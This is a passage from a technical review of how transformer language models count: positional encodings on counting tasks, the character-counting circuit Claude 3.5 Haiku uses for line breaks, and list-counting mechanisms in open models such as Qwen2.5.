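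Models without a positional encoding reached the best accuracy, but many of their training runs failed. Training succeeded more often with rotary models. The best rotary models used the same mechanism as the models without an encoding, and their attention scores came mostly from the slowest-rotating coordinates, which position barely affects. ALiBi models improved as the slope got smaller and the models became closer to having no encoding. With learned position vectors, heads gave more attention to particular positions in the string even though position was irrelevant to the count, and the models only estimated the number of ones.

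### Which encoding suits which kind of counting

Other experiments show that Golkar and colleagues' 2024 ranking depends on the task and the training set-up. Chang and Bisk made a more detailed comparison in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*. They trained GPT-2-style models with one, two or four layers, eight heads and 1,024 dimensions to output a running count at every token. For most tasks, the training sequences had 50 tokens and the test covered positions 51 to 100.

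They compared no positional encoding with sinusoidal, learned, rotary and scalar encodings. The scalar encoding stores the position in a single coordinate of the embedding. By default they also applied a random shift, which starts the position numbering at a random integer instead of 1, so that short training sequences can train the position vectors that longer sequences need. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four-layer models on sequences beyond the training length.

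| Task | None | Sinusoidal | Learned | Rotary | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting on from a given number | 46.1 | 48.6 | 51.9 | 98.9 | 83.8 |
| Count modulo 10, identical tokens | 11.8 | 100 | 100 | 11.8 | 12.1 |
| Selective count | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.5 | 98.2 |
| Selective count modulo 4 | 91.8 | 98.2 | 97.3 | 39.8 | 54.6 |

For selective counting modulo 4, the training sequences had 64 tokens and the test sequences had up to 128. All these figures are the best of five runs, so they show what is achievable more than what is typical. On the first task, the median run scored 26.6% with learned encodings, 30.7% with scalar encodings and 96.6% with rotary encodings.

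A model trained on at most 50 items has never had to output "51". Chang and Bisk first added the plain number sequence up to 100 to the training data. The models learned to reproduce it perfectly but still got 0% of the counts above 50 right. Putting a number in front of the list and having the model count on from there worked better. After "10", for example, the successive a's require the answers 11, 12, 13. Training then covers all the answers up to 100 without showing more than 50 a's in a list.

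Only four-layer rotary models were reliable on this task, and only up to about twice the training length. When Chang and Bisk trained them on 50 items and tested them on up to 200, accuracy fell to 22.1%. With training on 25 items instead, it fell to 11.4%. Chang and Bisk know of no general solution that a transformer could have learned for this task, so the 98.9% in the table probably reflects a good approximation over a limited range.

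In the task of counting modulo 10, the input is a single repeated token. Models with rotary or no positional encoding failed even on the training data, scoring about what a constant answer would get. Rotary encoding doesn't help because it leaves the identical values unchanged. Adding a start token raised both to 100% on the trained lengths. At positions 51 to 100, however, the models without an encoding scored 10% or less, and the rotary models scored between 28% and 42%.

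Models with sinusoidal or learned encodings can solve the task by subtracting position indices. If the random shift numbers the first token 37, for example, the token numbered 45 is the ninth. The model has to find the first token and then compare indices modulo 10, and Chang and Bisk looked for evidence of each step. Tiny one-layer networks could learn to pick out the first of many identical tokens with sinusoidal, learned or scalar encodings, but not with rotary encoding or none. In two-layer models trained to count modulo 10, they plotted the internal activity along its two main directions of variation. The positions formed ten clusters according to their last digit with sinusoidal and learned encodings, but not with the scalar encoding. The scalar model also failed beyond the training length.

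These clusters are positional features, and they would let a model output the right count without tracking how many a's have appeared. The evidence is correlational, since Chang and Bisk did not alter the clustered activity to see whether the answers changed. But the task allows few other explanations, because the repeated tokens differ only in position.

**Selective counting.** In this task, ten kinds of token appear in mixed order, and for each token the model must output how many of that kind have appeared so far. A token's position doesn't give the answer, and models without a positional encoding already scored 94.1% with two layers, compared with 32.6% for sinusoidal encodings and 13.9% for learned ones. A causal model can find the first token of a mixed sequence without an encoding because that token attends only to itself, while later ones blend several tokens together. A network with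 one head and four dimensions found the first token perfectly in sequences of up to 128 tokens, but failed once Chang and Bisk removed the causal mask.

Adding an explicit start token nearly closed the gap. One-layer models then scored between 98.3% and 99.5% with every encoding except rotary, which reached 68.2%. Chang and Bisk argue that models with position vectors need them to find a reference token but must ignore them when comparing tokens, and that a start token removes this conflict. Golkar and colleagues' poor results with learned vectors therefore don't show that such vectors are unsuited to selecting items. Some of their models also had start tokens, but the models were trained on a single sequence length, which may have encouraged them to rely on particular positions.

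Chang and Bisk found a different difficulty in rotary models. The attention score between two given tokens varied more with the tokens' positions in these models than in any others they measured, and it varied least in models with learned vectors. Golkar and colleagues' rotary models ignored position by using slow coordinates, but they were tested only on strings up to the training length, and within the training range Chang and Bisk's rotary models were also 99.7% accurate. On longer sequences, the slow coordinates turn to angles that never occurred in training, so a head that had learned to ignore position might well stop doing so.

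### Newer and larger comparisons

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared nine positional encodings in models of three sizes. They trained the models on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256. They too found that different tasks need different encodings, and none of the seven theories they examined accounted for all the results. Models learned to judge whether a string contains more ones than zeros (the majority task), and the best could still do this at eight times the training length. On parity, models failed to fit even the training examples.

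*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports the same division. Its models remained almost perfectly accurate on longer strings when comparing a count with a threshold or judging a majority, but not when computing parity. These results fit the theory in the previous section, where comparing counts is easy for attention and parity is hard.

Chang and Bisk's models scored 98.2% on selective counting modulo 4, even though parity, which is selective counting modulo 2, is hard for transformers. A likely reason is that their models had a target at every token, including early ones with very few items to count. A parity task with a target only for the whole string lacks these easier early targets.

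Measured generalisation on the majority task also depends on how one summarises the runs. Altabaa and colleagues count a task as solved if one trained model scores above 90% at every test size, after adjusting for chance. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026), models without an encoding trained on majority strings of up to 51 tokens averaged 82.6% at 511 tokens, across 20 random seeds. With a maximum training length of 21, the average at 211 tokens was 91.3%. These results show that models can generalise on this task, but a typical run may find only an approximate solution.

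### Keeping a count or recomputing it

Recurrent networks read one token at a time and update a single hidden state, which suits them to adding 1 at each step. Chang and Bisk trained them on the same tasks. A one-layer LSTM, a standard recurrent design, scored 100% on every task when tested on sequences longer than those in training. The simplest recurrent network did the same except on plain selective counting, where it scored 94.5%.

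The newer recurrent designs S4, Mamba and RWKV did worse, and none of them generalised on all the tasks. Mamba, for example, scored at least 96.6% on selective counting but never more than 16.6% on counting modulo 10. These designs simplify the recurrent update so that training can process many tokens in parallel, and Chang and Bisk suspect that this simplification caused the worse results.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for the running count inside networks trained to count. The model reads a start token, between 1 and 20 items and a trigger token, then must produce one response token per item and stop. The sequences contain no numerals. They compared two kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs, with two-layer, one-head transformers.

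The researchers used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching. It learns a rotation of the hidden state after which a few coordinates should carry a chosen variable, such as the number of responses still to come. The researchers copied only these coordinates from one run into another and checked whether the network then stopped where the copied count implied. On the main version of the task, which has three kinds of item, GRUs did so in 95% of cases and LSTMs in 99%. In the transformers, the same search for a running count succeeded only 11–13% of the time.

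Grant and colleagues then replaced the transformer's entire first-layer output at the latest token with the output from a different sequence. If later tokens built on a stored count, the model should have continued from the other sequence's count. Instead, rotary models kept to their original behaviour 96% of the time. The model may still compute a count at each token, but at later tokens it recomputes the answer from the whole sequence rather than using that count.

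A transformer needs another layer each time it adds 1 to a count stored at the previous token, so passing a count from token to token over 20 items would take about 20 layers. A two-layer model therefore has to gather the information from many tokens at once.

A transformer can solve this task by giving each item a value of +1 and each response a value of −1, then stopping when the values sum to zero. Attention returns an average instead of a sum, but the average is zero exactly when the sum is, so the model doesn't need to know the length. Grant and colleagues tested this on a simplified task with a one-layer transformer that had no positional encoding. They edited the attention calculation to include an additional token's contribution, and the stopping point moved as predicted every time.

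The rotary models appear to combine this method with position. In the ordinary task, the trigger is halfway between the start token and the stop token, so a model could stop once it is as far past the trigger as the trigger is from the start. Grant and colleagues noticed that response tokens received little attention, which is surprising if the model is counting them. When they patched the value assigned to each token, the rotary models behaved 80% of the time as the +1/−1 account predicts.

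Grant and colleagues then trained other models on sequences with "void" tokens scattered among the items. Void tokens take up positions but don't count as items, so the trigger no longer marks the halfway point. The figure for rotary models rose to 93.5%, which they take as evidence that the original models had partly relied on position. The paper's table also shows a rise from 88% to 98% for models without a positional encoding. Those models may have derived positions from the mask and the start token, but void tokens could also make the item values easier to find for some other reason.

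### How training encourages reliance on position

Fixed numbering is the simplest cause. If every training sequence starts at position 1 and contains only the item to be counted, then position 7 always goes with the answer 7, and the model can learn a separate answer for each position vector. This works until a sequence has more positions than there are learned vectors. *Rational Transductors* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with learned encodings to count modulo 5 on sequences of 40 tokens, and its accuracy dropped to chance as soon as the sequences got longer. Chang and Bisk's models, which also used learned encodings but were trained with random shifts, counted modulo 10 with 100% accuracy on sequences up to twice the training length.

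The shift makes the absolute index useless on its own, so a model has to learn a relation between two positions. These models still used position to count, by subtracting indices. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) goes further and omits positional encodings altogether, on the grounds that a model that encodes absolute position can't generalise to longer sequences. Chang and Bisk's results show that this claim is too strong. The 2026 paper also omits encodings because, in preliminary experiments, models that had them learned more complicated algorithms that were harder to interpret.

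Training on a narrow range of lengths has a subtler effect, because anything that stays constant in training can serve as a reference. Some of Golkar and colleagues' models had no start token. One of them used the closing brackets as its reference, since there were always four in training. It still worked on strings of 300 tokens but failed when there were only three regions. Another used the zeros, which make up about half of a random string. It worked with three regions but failed on the shorter strings, which have fewer zeros. A 512-token string has roughly 250 zeros and a 300-token string roughly 145, so a given number of ones would look about 1.7 times as large relative to the zeros in the shorter string. On strings like those in training, these models performed as well as the one that used a start token.

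The last cause, which is difficult to remove completely, is data in which count and position increase together. Grant and colleagues made each token before the trigger a void token with a probability of 0.2, so a list with ten real items has 12.5 tokens on average and typically varies by only about two. A model that multiplied the length by 0.8 would often be within one or two of the right number. To reach the 99% accuracy that Grant and colleagues required, it would also have to tell items from void tokens, but training could still leave it with a positional estimate alongside the count.

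## How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its position in a line

The small transformers in the previous section only had to count. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned the line-break task from ordinary text with fixed-width lines, such as source code, email archives and court rulings. Gurnee and colleagues' explanation of how it tracks its position in a line is the most detailed account yet of positional counting in a production model.

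The test texts were prose with the original line breaks replaced by new ones at a fixed width, always at the last word boundary that fit. The widths ran from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width. The model has to work out the line width, because the prompt never states it, and the number of characters in each token, because tokens reach it as ID numbers that don't show their length.

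The main example uses a line width of 50 characters. The current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long, so 8 remain. The next word should be "aluminum", which takes 9 characters with the space before it and doesn't fit, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which takes only 4 characters with the space and fits.

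### Adding up the characters

Haiku has learned to encode each token's length in the token's embedding. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens of each length from 1 to 14 characters. The averages lay roughly on a circle in order of length, and also rose and fell in a third dimension.

To get the character count, the model has to add up the lengths of all tokens since the last newline, which serves as a reference much as the start token did in earlier sections. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified head. Each token after the newline receives a fixed share $\alpha$ of the attention, and the newline receives whatever is left. The newline's value is zero, and the value of a token with $\ell$ characters is $\ell$ times a fixed vector $u$. After $j$ tokens, the head outputs

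$$(1-\alpha j)\cdot 0+\alpha\,(\ell_1+\ell_2+\dots+\ell_j)\,u,$$

which is proportional to the number of characters so far. The average acts as a sum here because the newline takes up the attention that the other tokens don't use. This attention runs out after $1/\alpha$ tokens, so a head with $\alpha=0.05$ could handle lines of up to 20 tokens.

The heads in Haiku's first layer are cruder. Each one attends only to the newline for the first $s$ tokens of the line, then spreads its attention over up to $r$ recent tokens. While it attends only to the newline, it writes an estimate of about $4s$ characters, because tokens average about four characters. Once it no longer attends to the newline at all, the line must contain at least $s+r$ tokens, and the head writes about $4(s+r)$. In between, it blends the two estimates in proportion to its attention. It also adjusts its estimate up or down if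 the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

In a hypothetical example, a head has $s=4$ and $r=8$, and its attention to the newline falls evenly from the fourth token to the twelfth.

| Tokens since the newline | Attention on the newline | Estimated characters, before correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 16 |
| 4 | 100% | 16 |
| 6 | 75% | 24 |
| 8 | 50% | 32 |
| 12 | 0% | 48 |
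| 20 | 0% | 48 |

Between 4 and 12 tokens, the blend gives exactly four characters per token. At the eighth token, for example, it is half of 16 plus half of 48, or 32. If the last four tokens have six characters each instead of four, the line is 40 characters long, and an ideal correction would add 8 to the estimate. Outside its range, the head gives the same estimate whatever the length, so the model needs several heads with different ranges.

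Gurnee and colleagues describe one real head. It attends to the newline for about four tokens after it, and then to roughly the last four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters and suppresses counts of 30 to 80. After that, its default estimate is about 40. Tokens shorter than four characters shift the estimate towards 10 to 35, and tokens of five or more characters shift it the other way.

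The combined output of five first-layer heads predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. With eleven heads from the first two layers, the $R^2$ is 0.97. The second-layer heads also respond to token lengths, but they can refine the first layer's estimate. Attention affects the count about four times as much as the feed-forward layers do.

Haiku starts with something close to a token position, counted from the last newline, and converts it into a character position. The positional encoding or the causal mask probably helps, because each head shifts its attention after a certain number of tokens. But neither could supply the character position, which depends on where the last newline was and how long each token is, so the model has to compute it. This position is also a count of characters, because each character advances the position by one.

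### Why the count lies on a curve

A linear probe can read the character count from the residual stream after the second layer with an $R^2$ of 0.985. However, Gurnee and colleagues found that the model stores the count in a more complicated way than as a single number along a straight line.

In a dictionary of 10 million features extracted from the model, which are directions that recur in its activity, ten respond to the character count. Each is active over a limited range, such as about 35 to 55 characters for one and 45 to 65 for another. The ranges overlap, so two features are active for most character counts, and they get wider as the count increases. Dictionaries of other sizes gave features with very similar ranges, so the division into ranges doesn't seem to be an accident of one dictionary. Some features split further, however. Three cover about 20 to 45 characters, but one responds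 at every line width, another responds more on wide lines, and the third responds more near the end of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among these averages, which form a continuous, twisting curve. In the first three dimensions, the curve looks like a helix. The ten features mark points along the curve, and combining the two or three active ones recovers the positions in between quite accurately.

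A curve keeps many counts distinguishable without using many dimensions. Giving each of the 150 counts its own dimension would take up a lot of the residual stream. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart to stay distinguishable despite noise, so the vectors for large counts would become very long. The normalisation steps in a transformer rescale vectors to a similar length, which would remove much of the difference in length between counts. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and differ in direction.

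A curve also makes it easier to compare two counts. If the current count $i$ and the line width $k$ were single numbers, the attention score would be proportional to $ik$, which keeps growing as $i$ grows. Adding a constant coordinate to each would allow the score $i-k$, as in the construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues, but that also rises steadily and never peaks at a chosen distance. Now put both numbers on a circle, at angles $\omega i$ and $\omega k$, and let the head turn the second vector back by $\omega\varepsilon$. The dot product becomes

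$$\cos\big(\omega\,(k-i-\varepsilon)\big),$$

which is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. The trigonometry is the same as in rotary encoding, but the angles come from character counts that the model has computed.

A single circle would be too imprecise. If one turn covered 150 characters, a five-character error in distance would lower the cosine by only about 2%. The extra dimensions add faster oscillations, which sharpen the peak. Because of these oscillations, vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those further apart have negative similarity, and those further apart still have positive similarity again.

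Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing" and show that it arises whenever many values have to fit into few dimensions. In their derivation, 150 points lie on a circle and each resembles only its neighbours. Keeping only the few dimensions that best preserve these similarities discards the smaller Fourier components, which produces ripples. They got the same effect in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels the rest. They also found similar curves in Haiku for the row and column numbers of tables. The shape therefore shows that the model keeps many ordered values distinct in few dimensions, but not how it computes or uses them.

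The researchers began with probes and patching and made little progress, because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They also had not expected the model to store the line width only at newline tokens. They found the right quantities through the dictionary features, but dozens of these features looked like vague newline features until the researchers tested them on text with controlled line widths.

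### Comparing the count with the line width

At each newline, Haiku stores the number of characters since the previous newline. It seems to compute this number in much the same way as the current count, but with a partly different set of attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how it combines the widths of several earlier lines. For example, it might use the longest width or average the most recent ones.

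Certain attention heads, called boundary heads, compare the current character count with the line width. Before these heads act, the direction for a count is only weakly aligned with the direction for the same line width, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25. A boundary head's query and key matrices rotate the two sets of directions so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. As a result, the head attends to the earlier newline when the current line is a little shorter than the limit. The same rotation works at any width, so lines of 50 and 80 characters don't require separate detectors. In a randomly chosen head from the same layer, the two sets of directions were almost unrelated.

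One head isn't enough, because it can give similar outputs at quite different distances. The first boundary head they describe could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Haiku combines about three heads in a layer, each with a different offset:

| Boundary head | Remaining characters at which its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

Each boundary head's output varies almost entirely along one direction, but the sum of the outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which the possible numbers of characters remaining in the line are evenly spaced. Two dimensions account for 92% of the variance in this representation. Several layers have similar sets of boundary heads.

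To determine whether the next word fits, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next token in nearly perpendicular directions, about 90% of the way through the network. Adding the two vectors therefore preserves both quantities, and a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that are too long. In the example, the model would compare the 8 remaining characters with the 9 that "aluminum" takes up.

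Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activity and tested it on real text. It reached an AUC of 0.91, which means that given a random place where the line should break and a random place where it shouldn't, the boundary ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from reducing the model's activity to three dimensions, and some from Haiku's mistakes in predicting the next word.

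In the attribution graph for the example, a feature that detects the approaching boundary and a feature that promotes the word "aluminum" both activate a late feature, which raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features suppress the newline when the next word just fits.

This account works best when one short word is clearly the most likely. A more general mechanism would move probability to the newline from every word that is too long to fit, but Haiku doesn't seem to do this. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a prompt, the model's predictions at the same place were quite different from those at the end of a line. They also haven't explained how the model handles words made up of several tokens.

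The position in the line remains useful after the line breaks. If a line ended 6 characters short of the limit, the next word must have at least 6 characters, because a shorter word would have fit. Haiku has features for how much room was left on the line when it broke, which could help it predict the next word.

### Changing the count

To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that contain it at a single early layer. As a control, they also removed the same number of random dimensions. Removing the curve's dimensions made predictions much worse where the next token was a newline, but hardly changed them elsewhere. Removing the two dimensions that represent the remaining characters had a similar effect.

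They also changed the count directly. In the aluminum example, they subtracted the average activity for 42 characters and added the average for another count $c$:

$$a_{\text{new}}=a-\mu_{42}+\mu_c.$$

The researchers changed the character counts represented at the last two tokens, "also" and "called", in three adjacent early layers. They kept the counts consistent by setting the one for "also" six characters below the one for "called". Changing only the six dimensions of the count curve altered whether the model broke the line. Substituting a different number of remaining characters also changed the prediction.

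However, the substitutions cover only one prompt and don't fully separate character count from token count. Lines with 60 characters usually contain more tokens than lines with 42, so the average activity for 60 characters also reflects a higher token count.

The length corrections in Haiku's heads and the accuracy of the resulting count are better evidence that it tracks characters. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to identify the exact count, and the probes' root-mean-square error was 5 characters. If token lengths typically differed from their average by 2.5 characters, which is only a plausible guess, an estimate based only on the number of tokens would be off by about 10 characters after 16 tokens. The model therefore appears to do clearly better than it could by counting tokens.

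An error of 5 characters is still too large when a single character decides whether "aluminum" fits. The count becomes more precise in later layers, where the representations of neighbouring counts are less similar. This may be why the model can often place line breaks correctly despite the imprecise early count.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for text that would disrupt the count. They noticed that, on other kinds of text, some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, sometimes attend to "@@" instead. This string appears in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file. In a diff, a line of code may need to be measured from somewhere other than the newline.

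The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended to the "@@" as well as to the newline, and the model stopped predicting the break correctly. The researchers also inserted 180 other two-character strings in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a newline somewhat from its original 0.79, but a newline usually remained the most likely prediction. A few had a large effect, and most of these also occur in code or as delimiters, such as ">>" and "}}".

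Strings that drew more attention away from the newline generally disrupted the prediction more. This supports the idea that the heads measure from a landmark and that "@@" can act as a competing landmark. The test was fairly demanding, because the researchers chose "@@" based on what they had observed in the heads. However, the relation across the other strings is only a correlation, and code-like strings could also make a line of prose less predictable for other reasons.

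The insertion also affected the model's answers when it was asked directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text. Swapping the order of the answer options didn't remove the effect. When the text after the "@@" was itself longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative as the shorter one. We would expect this if the model measured from the "@@" instead of the text's actual beginning.

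### The same count in open models

Other researchers can't inspect Haiku's weights, but they have looked for a similar mechanism in open models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model's most likely next token contained a newline where the line should break. Gemma-2-9B was right 77.9% of the time and Qwen3-8B 62.5%. The four sizes of GPT-2 scored between 12.3% and 19.7%.

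Size doesn't explain GPT-2's weakness, because Pythia-410m reached 63.8% with far fewer parameters than the largest GPT-2. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the two families' training data contained different amounts of fixed-width text. This is plausible, but the families also use different positional encodings (learned vectors in GPT-2 and rotary encoding in Pythia), so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

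The researchers then trained linear probes at every layer to predict the number of characters since the last newline. At the best layer, they averaged the activations for each count and measured how much of the variance among these averages lay in three dimensions.

| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
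| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The stronger models again arrange the counts along a smooth curve, but their curves need only three dimensions, while Haiku's needs about six. GPT-2's curve is much less regular. It turns in the same direction from one count to the next only 57.7% of the time, compared with 99.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

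A model's probe score doesn't reliably show how well the model places line breaks. Pythia-160m predicted only 36.1% of the breaks, yet the probe worked slightly better on it than on Pythia-410m. Gemma-3 models predicted between 63.9% and 75.1%, but the probe for Gemma-3-4B was among the weakest. A model may represent its position without using it well, or use it in a form that a linear probe detects poorly.

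In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, one full turn of the curve covers about 155 characters, close to the width of the test lines. This match may come from the method rather than the models, because principal component analysis, which finds the main dimensions, often turns a smooth sequence into slow waves that span whatever range the researcher has sampled. Repeating the analysis with narrower lines would show whether the period is a property of the models.

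Sinii and Balagansky also found single features that respond at particular distances from the newline, like those in Haiku. One in Llama-3.1-8B peaks near 62 characters, and one in Gemma-2-9B peaks near 69. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often missed their connection with position, which became clear only in plots of their activity against the character count.

**Where the count appears.** Haiku already has an accurate count in its first two layers, while probes work best at later layers in all seven models. But the layer where a probe works best may not be the one where the count has the most influence. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a smooth spiral in Gemma 3 4B only at layers 18 to 22, which matches the late peak in the table. Yet interventions on the same dimensions affected the model's predictions more strongly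 in layers 0 to 5. Gemma may therefore resemble Haiku more than the probes suggest, with an early count that is hard to detect but already affects its predictions.

**Tests in Llama.** To test whether Llama-3.1-8B uses its character count, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, removed the three main dimensions of the curve that represents the count at layer 5. At a line width of 150, this raised the average error in the model's predicted line breaks from 7.6 characters to 22.5. Removing three random dimensions had little effect.

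They then trained the model to arrange the counts at layer 5 on an ideal helix, without a training signal from its predictions. Its average error across all widths fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the line-break task. But when they copied just the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Llama uses these dimensions, but training on the helix must also have changed activity outside them, and much of the improvement seems to depend on those changes.

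The comparison with a target length also appears in another model. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. For targets of up to ten words, the model almost always got the length right. Three attention heads in layer 18 read the target from the prompt. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, one in the middle and one at the end, and their combined output increases as the sentence nears the target length.

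The same heads work when the model has to infer the length. In one experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and the beginning of a third. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activity at the closing delimiters of the first two strings with activity from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. So the closing delimiter stores the length of the string before it, just as the newline does in Haiku.

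In these heads, too, the target lengths and current positions lie on two curves, which line up where the position equals the target. The representations of target length also matched across tasks, even though one task measures length in words and another in characters. A length in one task corresponded to a fixed multiple of the length in the other, with an $r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97. The heads may therefore respond to a general measure of distance to a target. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study, so this isn't a fully independent replication, but the team used an openly available model, a different task and its own patching experiments.

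## How language models count the items in a list

A language model could count the items in a list by gathering information from all the tokens since a landmark, similar to how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters, or by passing a running total from one item to the next, as recurrent networks do. The small transformers that Grant and colleagues trained didn't keep a running total, but in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) found signs of one in Qwen2.5 7B.

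Each prompt gave the model a list of one to nine fruit names separated by commas, with the question either before or after the list. Some lists repeated one fruit and others mixed several.

### The number that each item carries

Standard tools for decoding intermediate activity gave noisy results for numbers, so Hasani and colleagues built CountScope, a form of activation patching. It uses a short prompt with one placeholder item and a question about how many items there are. The researcher copies the activity of a single token from another list, such as the fifth apple, into the placeholder and reads the model's answer. If the answer is 5, the copied activity carried something the model can use as a count of five.

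When the question came before a list of identical items, each item almost always produced the number of its place in the list. The right number had an average probability of 1.00 for each of the first five items and 0.84 for the eighth and ninth. In mixed lists, the results were much worse from the fourth item on. For the sixth item, the number 6 had a probability of 0.26, and 5 had 0.43.

The model's answer depends heavily on the last item in the list. Setting that item's activity to zero lowered the probability of the correct number by 0.95 on average, while erasing the activity of the whole question lowered it by 0.03.

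The model may not lose the count altogether when the last item is removed. Hasani and colleagues also replaced the last item's activity with that of the last item in another list. When the other list was longer, the model tended to output that list's count. When it was shorter, the model tended to output one less than the original count, as if it were using the count from the previous item. They conclude that the model outputs the largest count encoded in any item. This pattern was clear only when the question came before the list.

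### Passing the count along

If the model computes the count at each item from the count at the previous one, changing the count at one item should change the counts at all later items. To test this, Hasani and colleagues copied the last $k$ items of one list over the first $k$ items of another and let the model recompute everything after the copied items.

Suppose the source list has seven apples, the target list has five, and $k=2$. The target's first two apples now have the activity of the source's sixth and seventh. In CountScope, the target's third apple then gives 8 instead of 3. The last two apples continue the count to 9 and 10, so the model should answer $7+5-2=10$.

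The third apple still has the same token index and rotary angle. A model that read the count from the absolute index, or recounted the apples in the text, would still get 3. The 8 can reach the third apple only through the activations at the two apples before it. This is good evidence that the model passes something from item to item, although in a list of identical items it could be a place in the list as easily as a count of apples.

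Hasani and colleagues score these experiments by how far the probabilities move from the original answer $r'$ to the predicted answer $\tilde r$. With $P$ for probabilities before the intervention and $P^*$ for those after it, the score is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(P^*(\tilde r)-P(\tilde r)\big)+\big(P(r')-P^*(r')\big)\Big].$$

A complete switch gives a score of 1. The supplement to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* lists the probabilities after the intervention for Qwen2.5:

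| Question | Items copied | Predicted answer | Original answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the list | 1 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Before the list | 2 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Before the list | 3 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| After the list | 1 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| After the list | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| After the list | 3 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

When the question came first and three items were copied, the model gave the predicted answer every time. The score is below 1 only because the two answers are sometimes the same, for example when the source list has three items.

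Copying a single item never produced the predicted answer when the question came first. The score of 0.23 comes entirely from the original answer becoming less likely. Hasani and colleagues describe the counter as memoryless, meaning each update depends only on the most recent number. If so, one copied item should have been enough. The next item apparently needs at least two earlier ones to continue the count. Llama 3 behaved similarly, giving the predicted answer probabilities of 0.03, 0.70 and 0.86 after one, two and three copied items.

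The effect also nearly disappears when the question comes after the list. The causal mask then prevents the model from using the question while it processes the list. Yet Qwen's accuracy on identical lists was 91.7% in both orders, so it probably has another way to count, perhaps by gathering information from the whole list once it reaches the question.

Lists with groups of different fruits are further evidence against reading the count as an item's absolute index in the list. In "apple, apple, orange, orange, orange, peach, peach, peach, peach", the last apple, orange and peach carried counts of 2, 3 and 4. The count restarted with each new fruit, as a place within the current group would and an absolute index would not. If apples came back after a long enough gap, their count also restarted, even though a correct total would have to include the earlier apples. After a gap of only one item,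 the count continued.

Hasani and colleagues also shifted the count by adding vectors to the model's activity. To compute each vector, they averaged the activity at each place in the list over different fruits, then subtracted one place's average from another's. For example, adding the difference between places 3 and 6 to the activity at the third apple should make it act like the sixth. Shifts of one to four places scored between 0.60 and 0.85, and vectors computed from fruit also worked on lists of animals. Dai and Fan, however, could rarely change an answer by moving the final token's activity along a count direction. Differences between averages may capture more of the count than a single fitted direction, and these lists were also short.

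Hasani and colleagues acknowledge that none of this identifies the attention heads or feed-forward layers that perform the update. *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of CountScope and adds that results from very simple synthetic data are unreliable. Che, Xue and colleagues looked for these components in models that count objects in images. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 43 of 784 attention heads noticeably affected the count.

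### Commas as a shortcut

The weak results for mixed lists are puzzling, because Qwen gave the correct total for every mixed list in which each fruit appeared once. The commas explain how this is possible. From the second comma on, CountScope decodes each comma as the place of the item that comes next:

| Number of the item or comma | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed items: own place | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
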